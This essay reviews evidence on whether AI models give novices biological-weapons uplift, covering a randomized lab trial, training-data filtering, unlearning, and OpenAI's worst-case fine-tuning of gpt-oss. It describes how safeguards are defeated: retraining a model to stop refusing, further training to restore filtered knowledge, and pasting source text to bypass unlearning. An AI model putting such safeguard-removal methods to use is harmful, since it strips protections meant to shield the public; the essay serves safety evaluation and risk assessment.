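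Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the separate filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI but received no instructions for the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

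The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this figure was 2.5%, which researchers usually call significant. But there were five tasks, and with five independent comparisons there is a 23% chance that at least one looks significant by luck.

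Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of the steps, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The exception was the last step of a task that required participants to choose and join pieces of DNA, which very few people in either group completed.

### What nine successes can show

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared to help.

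A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. So if AI nearly doubled the number of novices who could do the work, a trial like this would miss the effect almost two times out of three.

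The trial could still rule out a very large increase. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. If the true rate with AI were 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and a result as low as four would be almost impossible. But the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.25, which is inside the interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not let a quarter of novices do this work in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models did not double a novice's chances.

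Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. I still think AI probably gives a small benefit, because the AI group was ahead at nearly every step.

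The internet group's five successes matter just as much for judging a block, because withholding every AI model would not have stopped them. If 1,000 similar people tried the same tasks with the internet alone, about 66 would finish. If AI multiplies that number by 1.32, about 87 would finish, so a perfect block on AI would prevent about 21 successes and leave 66. At 2.35, the top of the interval, it would prevent about 89 and leave 66.

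These numbers do not show how many people could carry out an attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. They also did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, so even those who succeeded did not show that they could complete a whole project alone.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Whether newer models would help more depends on why these ones helped so little. One explanation is that the work depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which would make sense if manual skills are easier to learn from video than from text. However, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which experts had expected to be hard because they thought it required tacit knowledge.

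Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans confirm this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND. They found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations with the models, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

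The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. But people who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

If the main obstacle was wrong advice, it is already disappearing, but a better chatbot will not remove the obstacle if it was mainly a lack of manual skill. SecureBio's scientists think people rely too much on the manual-skill explanation. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The results on growing cells fit this view, but the finding that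 only 5% to 7% of people finished the core tasks fits it less well. Basic skills may be easy to learn separately but hard to combine without a mistake.

Only another trial can show whether more accurate advice produces more successes. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models. In tests that Anthropic reported alongside Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote better protocols with AI than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 rather than 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the best protocols were not fully workable, and nobody tried them in a laboratory.

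A new trial would take time. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The results appeared six months after the last session. By then, open-weight models had probably matched the general ability of most of the models the participants had used.

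A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, proposes running such experiments about twice a year and relying on quicker written tests in between. The proposal applies only to releases a developer can reverse, so the developer of an open-weight model would need the evidence before publishing the weights.

It would also help to decide beforehand what result would be alarming. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. At the internet group's success rate, a fivefold uplift would mean about a third of novices with AI completed the core tasks.

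### Models that never read the material

Filtering the training data is meant to leave a model with nothing dangerous to tell a novice, whatever the novice asks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, but some were trained without certain documents about biology.

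A first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms typical of research that could bear on biological weapons. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents for the final phase of training and restored about half of them.

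O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with harmless questions on related biology, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. On the standard multiple-choice test, blind guessing among four answers scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model had scored only a little over 50%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

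The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training for the full 10,000 steps, although some test formats were easier to defeat by other means.

Circuit breaking leaves the training data unfiltered and scrambles the finished model's processing of an unwanted subject. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid it. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has little to recover.

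Even so, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what each model had originally processed, and an attacker could keep training. O'Brien and colleagues think the extra computing would be cheap and the real difficulty would be finding good text to train on. The harmless collection they used and its tests had cost over $200,000 to create. Filtering therefore makes access more expensive, which would stop many individuals but not a government that employs biologists.

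The researchers also tried to fill the gap with false information by adding rewritten scientific documents full of errors to the training data. This did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely resembled biology made the models better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests.

Filtering's effectiveness on a leading model is uncertain. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing offensive text. Hacking skill seems closer to a general tendency because it grows out of general coding ability.

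### Knowledge supplied by the user

A model can use information it never learned in training if the user includes it in the question. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the same is true after "unlearning", which is any method of removing something a model has already learned. Unlearning began as a way to honour people's requests to delete their personal data. An exact method leaves the model as if it had never seen the data, while methods that need less computation only approximate this.

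Suppose a developer removes everything about sourdough from a model, but the model still has general knowledge of flour, fermentation and ovens. If a user pastes in one page about keeping a sourdough starter, the model can combine it with that general knowledge and give advice on baking the bread. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". They conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough, and that a developer must also filter the model's inputs and outputs, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

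O'Brien and colleagues confirmed the problem in their filtered models by writing 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asking each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Models with circuit breaking did worse, because that method disrupts how a model handles the subject even when the prompt contains the facts. Combining the two methods protected better than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

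One can object that a user who supplies the dangerous text already has it, so the model has revealed nothing. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model with search tools can find a document on the web, so can a person. These arguments are convincing if the hard part is finding the information, but less so if it is understanding it, because an attacker might download a paper, fail to follow it, and ask the model to explain. A model that searches the web by itself could also find papers that a novice would not know to look for.

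The experiment does not settle the matter, because the researchers designed the questions so that anyone who had read the summary could answer them easily. It showed that a filtered model can find an answer in a short passage, but not that it can interpret a difficult paper or notice why an experiment has failed. A filtered model might lack the background for those tasks, like a layperson who can copy a sentence from a physics article but cannot use it.

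The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. The developer could train one model without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate library, and connect the library only for vetted users. A hospital researcher would then get full answers, while a stranger who got past the model's safeguards would get little sensitive information.

### Facts that a model can work out

A filter removes documents that state a fact, but the model may be able to infer the fact from other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless puzzles. In one, they gave a city a code name and trained a model further on only the distances between this city and others. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without any of the distances in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

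A person with a map could solve the same puzzle, since the distances to three known cities are enough to determine a location. The result is striking because the model combined facts scattered over many training examples. Developers cannot easily check for this, because each document looks harmless by itself. But the inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect it with the code name. Reconstructing a whole method from related science would be much harder.

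Later filtering experiments give indirect evidence on this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored no better than chance on the hardest version of their test, so they had evidently not worked out the missing facts from the biology that remained. This is reassuring for small models, but small models also did worst at the puzzles, so larger ones might still be able to work out the missing facts.

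A milder filter had no visible effect. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, it removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had the full amount, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. Gpt-oss could have learned the facts from the remaining text, without having to infer them. If 100 documents contain a fact, removing half leaves 50 to learn it from. To work, a filter probably has to remove nearly all the sources, as the strict one did, but this also removes much harmless material.

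AI agents could also reconstruct methods that developers withhold. Some developers of specialised AI tools for biology publish only part of their methods, for commercial reasons or to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a new test of whether agents can rebuild such tools from limited information. AISI expects agents to get better at this. An attacker who could not rediscover a withheld method might then be able to ask a general model to do it.

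### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. They wanted to find out what the worst users could do with the weights. Testing how often the model refused harmful requests would have revealed little, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. The team assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

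They first trained the model to stop refusing, which worked almost completely and did not reduce its other abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in each of the two fields. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models that anyone could already download.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In computer security, the extra training hardly helped, and gpt-oss never did better than o3. None of the models could break into any of the five simulated networks without hints.

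OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. If the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below that level too. The margin may have been small in biology, because OpenAI was already treating its next product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with other open-weight models to estimate the marginal risk of publishing its weights. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access on SecureBio's tests. But on most tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained the competitors, so it probably overestimated its retrained model's lead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly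 advancing what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 showed roughly how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but not how much attackers would gain from it, because o3 was available only with safeguards. In its biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, on the assumption that a determined person might get past them. For an attacker who couldn't, the useful comparison is between gpt-oss and other open models, and gpt-oss offered a little more than they did.

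OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and had a commercial reason to release the model. Such an attack can also show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the researchers managed to make it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Future attackers may have better methods and will still have the weights. The researchers also warn that developers must consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

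The laboratory trial, which was still running when OpenAI published gpt-oss, later gave some support to OpenAI's judgement on biology. Participants could use models including o3, and these did not produce a very large uplift, so a retrained gpt-oss of about the same ability probably would not have either. However, Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case, and their novices were much less skilled than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

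Every model failed OpenAI's computer security tests on simulated networks, but this was reassuring about open models only briefly. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack. This does not make gpt-oss more dangerous, and its marginal risk has probably fallen now that better open models exist. But a new model could now add little risk beyond existing open models and still cross a fixed danger threshold.
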